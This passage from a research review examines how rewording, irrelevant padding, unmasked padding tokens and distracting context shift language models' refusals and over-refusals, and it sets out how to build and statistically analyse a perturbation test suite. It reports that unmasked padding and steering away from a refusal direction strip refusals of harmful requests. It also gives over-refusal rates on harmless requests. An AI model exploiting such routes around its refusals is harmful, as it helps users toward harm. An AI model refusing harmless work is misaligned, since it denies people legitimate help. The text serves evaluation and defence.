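H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of responses labelled refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request refused in all 25 versions has an entropy of 0, and one with 20 refusals and five full compliances has an entropy of 0.72. The median was 0 for both models, so more than half of the requests were perfectly stable under rewording.

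The study reports no control that repeated the original requests unchanged, so it can't show how many non-refusals the rewording caused. Heverin also selected the requests because the models had refused them once, which introduces regression to the mean.

None of the changes affected only formatting, and some made the request milder. For example, one kind of rewording asked for a more general description, and another added safety restrictions. A model that refuses to write a ransom note but then describes such notes in general terms may have judged both requests correctly. Heverin would probably count the description as partial compliance, because that label covers refusals that include meaningful information about the requested item.

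### False refusals and answer format

Over-refusal may also depend on how the prompt asks for the answer. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models on three harmless classification tasks. Most prompts asked how one of 15 personas, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, would classify a text. The prompt had nine versions, which combined three wordings with three answer formats. The formats left the answer open, asked for only the label, or asked for only the label and required the model to choose one of the options.

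The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the version of the prompt. When asked to rate offensive language, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. Averaged across models, refusal rates were 14.7% for offensiveness, 5.6% for politeness and 1.4% for a task about logical relations between sentences.

The prompt's low ranking hides large effects in some models. Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the offensiveness prompts that left the answer open, but only 13.2% of all offensiveness prompts. The three answer formats were about equally common, so almost all of its refusals must have come from the open format. The same calculation gives the same result for Qwen1.5 32B. Many of the other models almost never refused, so the prompt could have little effect on their refusal rates, which lowered its average influence.

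Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models tend to refuse more when the answer is open, but this does not seem to hold for the two Llama 2 models. Llama 2 13B refused 74.3% of open prompts, less than its overall rate, so it must have refused restricted prompts more often.

Asking only for a label also changes the task slightly, so these results do not isolate the effect of formatting either. A model that declines to explain why a text is offensive may be willing to label it. The method for detecting refusals was also crude. It counted any response that began with a listed phrase, such as "I cannot", "sorry" or even "no,", as a refusal, and a model is more likely to begin an ordinary answer this way when the prompt is open.

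### Filler tokens left in the input

Among the tests that leave the wording of the request unchanged, the clearest result on refusals comes from a simulated software fault. When a program processes several requests together, it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. These tokens are different from the padding text in the earlier experiments. An attention mask, a list of which tokens the model should process, normally hides them. Without the mask, the model treats them as part of the request.

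In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when padding tokens are left unmasked by putting up to 128 of them before each prompt. They tested ten open models, but reported the effect on harmful requests only for Llama 3.1 8B. That model refused most of 200 harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but with 128 it gave harmful responses to 77.5% of them, according to a guard model.

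A developer who checked only Llama 3.1 8B's answers to harmless questions might have missed the loss of refusals, because unmasked padding did not badly degrade those answers. It did severely degrade the ordinary answers of several older or smaller models. In one example, Llama 2 7B produced an empty response or gibberish with eight or more padding tokens.

The number of padding tokens depends on the longest request in the batch. A 50-token request batched with a 178-token one would receive 128 padding tokens. With this fault, whether a model refused could depend on which other requests were in the same batch. The result is not evidence about software that masks its padding correctly, and one model is too few to show how common the effect is.

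### Layout and tool descriptions in agents

None of these refusal studies changes only the visible layout of a request, and none gives the model tools. They therefore don't show whether an agent would refuse differently if its tool descriptions were in another order or its search results arrived as plain text instead of JSON. The closest evidence is the two-by-two test by Takehi and colleagues. Prompt structure made almost no difference in that test, but the structured prompt also contained extra instructions.

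If formatting affects refusals as it affects classification, changing the layout would probably change a large model's average refusal rate by only a few percentage points, with larger changes on some types of request. This is a guess based on tasks in which the model chooses a single label. Given a new format, an agent could also misread a tool's output and fail at the task, or refuse only after its first tool call.

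## Why irrelevant content changes refusals

In Hadeliya and colleagues' experiment, long stretches of random text made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more harmful tasks and Grok 4 Fast refuse fewer. Irrelevant content could affect refusals for at least six reasons, and several may apply at once. Most of the evidence for them comes from studies of factual questions, mathematics or over-refusal, because almost nobody has examined a model's internal workings while irrelevant content changed its refusals.

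### The request loses weight

Most language models read their context through components called attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on a weighted average of what those tokens contain. New tokens therefore take weight from the ones already there. If each of the n tokens of a request scores g higher than each of m tokens of padding, the request's share of the weight is

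n·eᵍ / (n·eᵍ + m).

For a 50-token request with g = 5, the request's share of attention is 88% with 1,000 tokens of padding, 43% with 10,000 and 4% with 200,000. Real attention heads differ widely, and some may give padding almost no weight, so the example only shows how the share could decline.

If padding changes refusals by drawing attention weight away from the request, the effect should grow with the padding's length, depend little on its content, and shrink when the request is repeated near the end. Repeating the request did reduce failures in the experiment by Takehi and colleagues, although a tool that only returned the original image did not. The evidence on length fits less well. Ten tokens of pseudo-words disturbed answers to exam questions, though so few tokens can't take much weight. Llama 3.1 8B also lost a third of its accuracy when Du and colleagues masked the filler so that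 it received no weight. Distance from the request must therefore matter in some other way too.

### Training on short requests

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of harmful requests and suitable replies. If those examples are mostly short and plain, the training doesn't establish how the model should respond to the same request after 50,000 tokens of tool output, and it might refuse more or less often. Outsiders usually can't check directly what the examples look like, because developers rarely publish their safety data.

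This explanation predicts that training with irrelevant text would reduce the problem. *Reasoning Shift* tested this on mathematics by further training a version of Olmo 3 7B on a tenth of its original reasoning data, with up to 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare or unrelated conversation added to most examples. Before this training, adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare shortened the model's reasoning from 2,671 tokens to 1,908. Afterwards, the reasoning hardly shrank, from 2,869 tokens to 2,806.

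The benefit to accuracy was much smaller. The loss caused by Shakespeare fell from 3.1 points to 2.3, but the loss caused by 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation grew from 5.4 points to 6.3. A gap in training seems to explain why the reasoning became shorter, but not most of the errors. Similarly, an agent might learn to write out a safety check in a long context without the check becoming more reliable.

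### Surface cues

A model may also refuse because of words that are typical of harmful requests, whatever the user wants. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, describe the information in a request x as

φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x),

where φ_sem is the user's intent and φ_surf is the surface pattern of words. (This is a way of thinking about the problem, and they do not claim that a network stores the two separately.) They suspected that the stock sentence at the start of many training refusals, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", teaches models to rely on the surface pattern.

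To test this, they fine-tuned the base versions of four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Only the form of the refusals differed between versions of the training data. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then complied with two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that sound risky, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?"

| Refusals in the training data | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct | Harmless: XSTest-Safe | Harmless: OKTest |
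|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |
| Explanation in general terms | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |

Removing the stock sentence from the explained refusals greatly reduced over-refusal, partly by making the refusal threshold less cautious. Calculated from the rates on MaliciousInstruct and XSTest-Safe, the threshold c rises from −1.17 to −0.50, and the discrimination measure d′ rises from 1.77 to 2.11. With AdvBench as the harmful set, d′ rises further, to 2.61. Discrimination therefore probably improved too, though the harmful and safe prompts are not matched pairs.

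Kim and Kim also deleted words from harmless requests to see which ones most affected the start of Llama's reply. After training with the stock sentence, these words merely sounded risky in 48 of 79 XSTest-Safe requests, were uninformative in 24, and were relevant to the meaning in 7. After training on explanations alone, they were relevant in 78 of the 79.

Putting "Thank you for asking!" before each explanation also lowered compliance on XSTest-Safe, from 71% to 44%, so the refusal wording was not the only cause. This suggests that any fixed opening encourages the model to rely on surface patterns. Another test trained five models, each with the stock sentence only on requests containing one chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot". Each model complied less with harmless requests containing its own word than the other four models did, by 11 percentage points on average. This is suggestive,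 not conclusive, because there were only 50 requests per word. Compliance on requests containing "money" also fell from 60% to 42% or lower in all five models, so the effect was not limited to the chosen word.

In these experiments, the cue words were in the request itself. If models respond to cue words in distractors the same way, distractors with alarming words should raise refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while neutral ones should have little effect. Maskey and colleagues' results fit this account, since one harmful passage doubled Llama's refusals of harmless questions. But this account doesn't explain why random text lowered Grok 4 Fast's refusals, unless that text also made the model give less weight to the cues.

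### Internal refusal activity

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues linked refusal to a single direction in a model's hidden states. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppressed refusals of harmful ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes the direction by subtracting the mean hidden state for harmless requests from the mean for requests that the model should refuse. Maskey and colleagues compute their steering vector similarly. If r is this difference scaled to length one, the dot product h·r measures how strongly a hidden state h points towards refusal.

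Suppose a model refuses whenever h·r exceeds some threshold. Padding that changes the hidden state h by δ then changes h·r by δ·r. If δ·r is the same for every request, h·r changes equally for harmful and harmless requests, so c shifts and d′ stays the same. If δ·r varies from request to request, the model also becomes worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The theory doesn't determine whether δ·r is positive or negative, so the same text could make one model more cautious and another less.

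No published study appears to have compared these readings with and without padding. The closest is *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which presented questions about hazardous knowledge in two formats. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reading was higher for refused open-ended questions than for multiple-choice ones. The order was the same in Qwen3 8B, but the values were near zero and the model refused few questions. Changing the format also changed the task, so this is only weak evidence about irrelevant content.

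Steering experiments show that the direction affects behaviour. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, pushing a model away from it cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while refusals of benign requests stayed at zero. The size of the effect varies. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that pushing models towards refusal produced large increases in refusals in Llama models and smaller ones in Gemma models. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), where models should decline if a picture lacks the necessary information, one fixed direction raised refusals by 1.1 to 15.1 points, depending on the model and the surrounding instructions. The same internal shift from padding could therefore change refusals a lot in one agent and hardly at all in another.

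A single direction may also be too simple an explanation of refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* cites work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which models represented harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at later tokens. Padding could make a model miss the harm or stop it from acting on harm it has detected, and we can't tell which from refusal rates.

Most language models process text from left to right, so later tokens can't alter the hidden states at earlier ones. Hadeliya and colleagues placed random padding tokens after the task, so the model's internal representation of the task's own words was the same as without padding. The padding must have changed the refusals later, as the model used that representation.

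### Words carried over from the context

*Llama See, Llama Do* measured contextual entrainment, the tendency to repeat words from the context, by placing text before factual questions. Putting a single random word before a question, such as "Promotion" before one about the colour of mangoes, made that word more likely as the answer. Distracting words usually started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the context could make them 10 to 100 times more likely.

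The measure is the change in a word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability:

Δ = logit(word | context) − logit(word | no context).

If the other logits stay the same, the odds of the word increase by a factor of e^Δ. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports an average Δ of 1.97 for a random word in a 13-billion-parameter model, which multiplies the word's odds by about 7. An increase of this size would raise a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%, but a probability of 50% to 88%. Entrainment this strong would therefore mainly change decisions where the probabilities of refusing and complying were already close.

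In an agent, a log full of earlier refusals should make another refusal more likely, and a log full of tool calls should make another call more likely. This seems plausible, but the experiments tested only factual answers and opinions. Entrainment also can't easily explain why pseudo-words affect exam answers.

There is good causal evidence for entrainment itself. *Llama See, Llama Do* identified 36 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 attention heads that together produced most of the effect for questions about capital cities. Switching off these heads dropped the distracting word from about 38th place among the model's predictions to about 1,290th, with little loss of other abilities. Each type of fact had a different set of heads, but *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) later found a shared set, 2% to 4% of all heads, that worked across types.

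Larger models are not simply better at ignoring context. Kukreja and colleagues fitted the effect E for a model with N parameters to a power law,

E(N) = a·Nᵇ.

The exponent b was +0.22 for random words and +0.09 for irrelevant true statements, but −0.13 for related statements and −0.33 for false ones. From the smallest model to the largest, the effect of random words more than doubled, while the effect of false statements fell to a quarter. Liu and Chu found that entrainment of whole sentences declined with size in newer models. The two results may be compatible, because Liu and Chu's factual test used related or false statements, and Kukreja and colleagues also saw a decline for those. The effect of random words grew with size in older models, so it is unclear whether large current models share this weakness.

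### Shorter reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and may recognise a harmful purpose only when it checks its first impression. *Reasoning Shift* found that irrelevant text mainly removes such checks. In Qwen3-32B, irrelevant text shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12.4% and the reasoning after that answer by 36.1%.

To test whether the irrelevant text was directly responsible, the study deleted the last 64 tokens of nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue with different amounts of irrelevant text in its context. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. For the same reasoning, it also gave the highest confidence rating more often, in 85% of cases with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text compared with 41% with none. The model usually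 dismissed the added text as irrelevant in its reasoning, so a model can recognize a distractor and still be affected by it.

If this carries over to refusals, an agent in a long context would rely more on its first impression. It would comply with more disguised harmful requests and refuse more harmless requests that sound alarming. Its responses to explicit requests would change little. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that written reasoning and internal activity both influence refusals, and that changing the internal activity was less effective while the reasoning stayed fixed. But no experiment has shown that padding changes refusals by shortening reasoning, and the explanation can't apply to GPT-4.1-nano, which has no reasoning mode.

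### Training for the same answer

If irrelevant text changes refusals, one remedy is to train a model to respond the same way with and without it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of this method. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a clean prompt, then learns to give the same answer y when the prompt contains added text. Training minimises

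−log π(y | prompt with added text),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to its earlier answer. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead minimises the squared distance between the hidden states for the two prompts, over the ending that both share.

Before training any model with ACT, Irpan and colleagues copied hidden states from clean multiple-choice questions into the same questions with a user's wrong suggestion added. Gemma 2 2B then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49% without the copied states. This shows that the suggestion influences answers by changing hidden states, but it doesn't show which changes affect refusals.

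Irpan and colleagues tested refusals with text designed to get around a model's safety training, so their results are weaker evidence about ordinary padding. After BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to refuse 5.7% of harmful requests and refused 24.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. After ACT, it failed to refuse 38.1% of the harmful requests and refused 11.7% of the harmless ones. These rates give a d′ of 2.27 for BCT and 1.49 for ACT, and a c of −0.45 for BCT and 0.44 for ACT. The model therefore distinguished harmful from harmless requests better after BCT, but it was also much readier to refuse, probably because every training example had a refusal as its target. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests would reduce the over-refusal, but they did not test this.

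Consistency training may also teach a model to ignore useful context. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used four consistency training methods to teach two small models to disregard hints like "I believe the answer is B". Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. For refusals, the equivalent would be an agent that ignores a relevant employer's policy as readily as it ignores an irrelevant museum guide.

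The position of the hints also mattered. Training placed every hint before the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, ACT removed 82% of the influence of wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% for hints of similar strength placed after them. This supports the idea that training on one layout may not carry over to another. Placing the training hints in several positions made BCT effective against hints at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it halved BCT's benefit when the hint came first.

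Consistency training is only useful if the model's original behaviour is good. Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a result by Africa and Mani in which consistency training worsened existing misalignment. No published study appears to have trained a model to keep its refusals the same with and without neutral padding.

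### Removing the text and reasoning for longer

Removing irrelevant text partway through a model's response is more informative than removing it before the model starts, which just recreates the original test. *Reasoning Shift* took reasoning that models had written with irrelevant text in the context, added an instruction to check everything again, and let the models continue with or without that text. The table shows accuracy on hard mathematics problems.

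| Model | Never any irrelevant text | Irrelevant text, no recheck | Recheck, text kept | Recheck, text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Gemma recovered most of its losses once the padding was removed, but Qwen did not, partly because of the reasoning it had already written. An agent that filters its context after several steps could likewise still be following a plan influenced by the padding.

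Filtering the content before each decision would avoid some of this, but the filter has to identify what is relevant. If it removes a policy that forbids an action, the agent may overstep its authority. If it removes the evidence that an alarming request is legitimate, the agent may wrongly refuse the request. The mathematics experiments can't measure either risk.

Telling models to use maximum effort helped only a little. Accuracy under irrelevant text rose by 2.7 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Gemma, but fell by 2.2 for gpt-oss-120b. With the instruction, gpt-oss-120b wrote 14% more reasoning, but irrelevant text still cut its reasoning by half. Higher reasoning settings made exam answers more stable in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so a built-in setting may work better than a request in the prompt. It is unknown whether either reduces lost refusals or over-refusals under padding.

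### Opposite effects in different models

| Explanation | Prediction for refusals | Evidence so far | Can it explain opposite effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request loses weight | larger change with more text, smaller if the request is repeated | repetition helped, but very short padding also disturbs exam answers | only if models behave differently when the request fades |
| Training on short requests | training on varied contexts helps | restored the length of reasoning but little accuracy | yes, because the direction is not fixed |
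| Surface cues | alarming text raises refusals, neutral text does little | strong for words in the request, limited for added text | yes, if models learned different cues |
| Internal refusal activity | padding shifts the internal reading and the refusal rate together | not measured with padding | yes, because the shift can have either sign |
| Words carried over | earlier refusals encourage refusal, earlier tool calls encourage action | shown for factual answers and opinions | not easily, if the models read the same text |
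| Shorter reasoning | more errors in both directions on unclear requests | shown for mathematics and science | partly, but not in models without reasoning |

The first explanation can produce opposite effects if each model has a default response that takes over as the request fades. Let q be the model's refusal rate for the request alone, b its refusal rate when the request has no influence, and w the influence that remains. A simple model of the observed rate is

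R = w·q + (1 − w)·b.

GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate started at about 5% and Grok 4 Fast's at about 80%. If the default b were around 40% for both, padding would raise GPT-4.1-nano's rate and lower Grok's. This would fit the reported fall to 40% for Grok, but the other reported fall, to 10%, would require a much lower default. GPT-5's refusal rate held steady, which would mean that w stayed close to one.

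This account is speculative, and a constant default can't explain why GPT-4.1-nano refused less with 800,000 tokens than with 200,000. But it predicts that refusal rates for harmful tasks and their benign counterparts should converge as the request loses influence, whereas a uniform shift in internal refusal activity would move both rates in the same direction.

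## How to build a perturbation suite

A single test with padding can't show whether an agent is robust, because chance, a shifted refusal threshold and lost ability can all produce the same change in its refusal rate. A perturbation suite is a set of test items that an evaluator runs unchanged and under many perturbations. It can separate these causes if the evaluator chooses the items, controls and analysis before seeing any results.

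### Items and benign twins

The suite needs three kinds of task that the agent should decline. Harmful items are explicit, like the request for a drug-selling website. Borderline items are less obviously harmful, and models refuse them inconsistently. Out-of-scope items are harmless in themselves but exceed what the user or operator has allowed, such as deleting emails when the agent only has permission to archive them.

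Each item also needs a benign twin. For an out-of-scope item, the two versions can differ by one line in the operator's policy, which grants the permission in the twin and withholds it in the original.

A shifted threshold affects borderline items most. A shift that lowers the refusal rate on a borderline item from 50% to 36% would lower it on an explicit item only from 99% to 97.5%, so a suite of explicit items could miss the shift. Borderline items are also the noisiest, so each of the three groups needs its own results.

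Evaluators usually find borderline items by running a pilot. They should not reuse the pilot runs as the baseline, because regression to the mean could then look like an effect of the perturbations.

The correct decision also has to be clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses test questions to detect whether further training has changed a model's tendencies, including its willingness to refuse. Kaplan kept a question only if no reasonable reviewer would dispute the right answer. If the answer depended on who had authority, the setting had to establish that. The second rule matters most for out-of-scope items, because an agent can't respect an unstated limit.

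A suite can also lean heavily towards one topic by accident. Indira Saravanan and Fraser generated 987 harmful questions from Wikipedia, and 304 of them were about explosives. They ran their experiments on a balanced set of 346, with at most 20 questions from each subcategory.

### Perturbations and irrelevance checks

A perturbation generator is a program that takes an item and returns a changed version. Its settings should include the type, amount, position and format of the content. It should save every output so that each model receives the same inputs.

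In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues built generators of this kind for ordinary agent tasks. One rewrites the user's instructions, with settings that range from swapped synonyms to the typos and abbreviations of real users. Another renames the tools' parameters and changes their data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". The program translates the new names back before a call runs, so the simulated environment stays the same.

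The second generator's strength settings are less suitable for finding causes. The mild setting changes only names, the medium one also changes data formats and structure, and the severe one adds abbreviations and irrelevant text. If performance fell only at the severe setting, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the amount of change or the irrelevant text caused it.

Rewriting can also change the task. In one published example, the original prompt asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rewritten prompt asks whether the tower is in France and then asks for the population of Paris, which gives away two steps of the problem. The filter applied to the rewrites removes formatting debris and very short outputs, so it would not catch this change.

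Incorrect paraphrases are fairly common. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions, and a member of the group checked them all. About 90% were correct for one benchmark and 84% for another. On the second benchmark, two annotators agreed on 92% of a sample, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.49 because nearly all the paraphrases were correct, which made chance agreement high.

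Rewritten requests still need manual checking when a suite measures refusals, because faulty ones can distort the refusal rate. Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing the faulty paraphrases hardly changed the ranking of models, and concluded that manual checking may be unnecessary. But a faulty paraphrase may affect every model about equally and leave the ranking intact, whereas a perturbation suite measures how much one model changes. Suppose an agent refuses 90% of harmful requests, and 10% of the rewritten requests are no longer harmful. If the agent correctly carries those out, its refusal rate falls to 81% even though it is no less robust.

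An irrelevance check for rewritten requests can work as follows:

1. Give reviewers the original and the perturbed version in random order, without saying which is which.
2. Have them decide what the agent should do in each case, and name the words that settle it.
3. Reject the perturbation if the correct decision differs, or if the new version contains a new reason to refuse or comply.
4. Apply the same check to the benign twin, because a sentence can be irrelevant to a harmful request and relevant to its twin.

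Models can do most of this reviewing if people check a sample. Long padding might distort the reviewing model's judgement just as it might distort the agent's, so the reviewer should read the added text in short pieces, each beside a brief description of the task. For formatting changes, a program can do much of the checking by converting the new format back and confirming that only the layout has changed.

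### Controls

The most important control is a second block of unchanged runs, which the evaluator treats as another perturbation. Kaplan calls this a null test. If the second block differs clearly from the first, something other than the perturbations has changed, such as the provider's version of the model.

A suite must also be able to detect a change when there is one. Kaplan checked this with "known doses", training models on medical advice in which the harmful share ranged from none to all. A refusal suite can use a simpler check, such as a system prompt that tells the agent to be more cautious. If the suite misses the resulting change in refusals, then finding no change under padding is weak evidence that padding has no effect.

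A length-matched control separates the effect of content from the effect of length. If the perturbation is 10,000 tokens of server logs, the control is 10,000 tokens of neutral text in the same position, counted with the tested model's tokenizer. The evaluator should also measure how well the agent completes the benign twins it accepts, to check whether the perturbation has reduced its ability.

### Crossing the factors

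Suppose an evaluator puts a short extract from a novel before the request in one test and a long server log after it in another. Any difference in refusals could come from the type of text, its length or its position. The evaluator can separate these effects by crossing the factors, which means testing every combination. Two types, two lengths and two positions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions.

The effect of length is the average of the four long conditions minus the average of the four short ones. Both groups have the same mix of types and positions, so neither factor can explain the difference. Every run is used in all three comparisons. Varying one factor at a time from a single starting condition would require twice as many runs for the same precision.

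Crossing the factors also reveals effects that appear only when factors are combined. For example, a long text might reduce refusals when it comes after the request but have no effect when it comes before. The average effect of length would then be half its effect after the request, so the results should also show the eight conditions separately.

Each condition also needs several different texts, so that one unusual server log can't determine the result.

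### Repeated runs and fixed settings

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between testing more items and running each item more times. The table assumes 1,000 runs per condition, an agent that refuses about 90% of the time, and a true effect that varies between items with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

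| Items | Runs of each item | Standard error of the average change | Standard error of one item's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points | 42 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.5 points | 19 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1.9 points | 9 points |

Running each of 100 to 200 items five to ten times is a reasonable compromise, since the suite has to measure both the average and each individual item. Adding more items improves the estimate of the average slightly, while the estimates for individual items get much better with more runs.

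Larsen recommends fewer runs for finding a model's usual decision on a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the result of repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Using three responses raised the match only to about 95% at higher temperatures. Measuring a drop in the refusal rate from 95% to 85% takes more runs, because the model usually refuses at both rates.

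Lowering the temperature to save runs is a mistake unless the agent will also be deployed at that temperature. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variation between runs disappears, but the variation between questions triples, and extra runs can't reduce that. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for models that allowed it, and acknowledge that this may overestimate reliability.

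The reasoning setting can hide a change. In Kaplan's experiment, Qwen3.5-9B's answers changed steadily as the harmful share of its training data grew, but only with reasoning off. With reasoning on, they showed no drift even when three-quarters of the data was harmful. Kaplan studied training, not added text, but an operator who might switch reasoning off should run the suite with reasoning on and off.

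The judge, its prompt and its labels should also stay fixed. The evaluator should remove the padding from the transcript before the judge reads it, so that the padding can affect the agent's decision but not the label. The evaluator should also write down in advance which comparisons matter, how large a change counts as important, and how to handle failed runs.

### Paired tests and resampling

Every item appears in both conditions, so the analysis should compare each item with itself. For one run per condition, the standard method is McNemar's test. It ignores items with the same decision in both conditions. Let b be the number of items that the agent refused only without the perturbation, and c the number that it refused only with it. If the perturbation makes no difference overall, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

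(b − c)² / (b + c),

which exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time by chance.

If padding removes 12 refusals and adds 4 in a suite of 100 items, the refusal rate falls by 8 points and the statistic is 64 / 16 = 4.0, just above the limit. With so few flips, it is safer to calculate the exact probability, as for 16 tosses of a fair coin. A fair coin would produce an imbalance at least this large 7.7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that padding changes the refusal rate. If padding had removed 8 refusals and added none, the rate would also have fallen by 8 points, but the probability would be only 0.8%.

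With several runs per item, the evaluator computes each item's refusal rate in both conditions and takes the difference. To estimate the uncertainty in the average difference, the evaluator draws items at random with replacement, keeping all of each item's runs together, and recomputes the average. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form a confidence interval. Zhang and colleagues resampled whole questions in this way.

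Treating every run as independent would make the interval too narrow. One of Miller's examples closely resembles a perturbation suite, with 250 arithmetic questions each translated into several languages for a total of 2,500. Treating all 2,500 as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but accounting for the link between versions of the same question raised it to 1.62 points. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides established methods for such comparisons, including paired ones and corrections for repeated runs.

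Researchers should report three measures separately: the average change, INS (the mean size of each item's change) and WTD (the mean loss among the worst-affected items). They should correct INS and WTD for the noise floor.

WTD also needs many items. In the split-sample check by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 lost 23.5 points on the worst tenth of hard multiple-choice questions. Even with 500 questions and 40 runs of each, the 95% interval ran from 14.3 to 33.7. In a suite of 50 items, the worst tenth would be only five items.

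Rabanser and colleagues score robustness differently, as

min(accuracy when perturbed / accuracy at baseline, 1).

This ratio suits their comparison of agents' success at ordinary tasks, but it would be a poor measure of refusals. A rise in refusals of harmful tasks would score a perfect 1, even if the agent had also begun to refuse the benign twins. Flips that cancel out also leave the ratio unchanged. Nearly all of their 15 models scored close to the maximum under changed data formats and simulated tool failures, but they may not have completed the same tasks each time. Scores under rewording varied widely.

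Their measure of consistency is easier to adapt. If the agent refuses an item in a share p of its runs, the item scores (2p − 1)², and these scores are averaged over all items. An item scores 1 if the agent always or never refuses it, 0.64 if it refuses 90% of the time, and 0 if it refuses half the time. With few runs, the score is too high. An agent that decides by tossing a coin would average 0.2 with five runs per item instead of 0, so comparisons should use the same number of runs per item.

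Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but severe failures. For the same reason, a refusal suite shouldn't combine its results into one number.

### How luck misleads

If an evaluator runs 100 items once in each of 20 equivalent formats, and the agent refuses each item with probability 0.9, chance alone produces an expected gap of about 11 points between the highest and lowest refusal rates. The format with the lowest rate would typically show about 84%, but its expected rate on a rerun would be 90%.

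Testing each perturbation separately causes a similar problem. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.25% to count as significant. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large.

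The tests in a suite aren't independent, because they all use the same baseline. If the agent happened to refuse unusually often in the baseline runs, every perturbation would appear to lower refusals. The baseline should therefore have more runs than each perturbation. A common rule is to multiply the number of runs per perturbation by the square root of the number of perturbations, so a suite with ten perturbations would have about three times as many baseline runs as runs of each perturbation.

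Small suites also miss real changes. Suppose a perturbation lowers an agent's refusal rate on harmful tasks from 95% to 90%, which doubles the number it doesn't refuse. An evaluator who uses different items in each condition and runs each item once needs about 430 independent items per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop.

Using the same items in both conditions may reduce that number. If the perturbation removes refusals on 5% of items and adds none, about 155 pairs are enough. If it removes refusals on 7% and adds them on 2%, about 280 pairs are needed. Pairing doesn't reduce the number when decisions on the same item are no more alike than decisions on different items.

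Even if an agent refuses in all 300 independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its true failure rate is about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At that rate, an agent would fail to refuse about 100 out of 10,000 harmful requests. If the 300 trials were five runs of each of 60 items, the limit for new items could be close to 5%, because there might be only 60 independent observations.

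Finding no significant change in refusals doesn't prove that they stayed the same. To claim robustness, the evaluator sets a margin in advance, such as 3 points in either direction, and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies inside it. With that margin, an interval from −2 to +1 supports the claim, while one from −7 to +3 is inconclusive, even though it includes zero and the change is therefore not significant.

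### Random samples and the worst case

A suite can estimate either the average effect of the perturbations or the effect of the worst one. Mizrahi and colleagues define measures of both for the accuracy of a model on a task. If I is the set of instruction paraphrases and ε(i) is the model's accuracy with paraphrase i, the average performance is

AvgP = (1/|I|) Σᵢ ε(i),

and the maximum performance is

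MaxP = maxᵢ ε(i).
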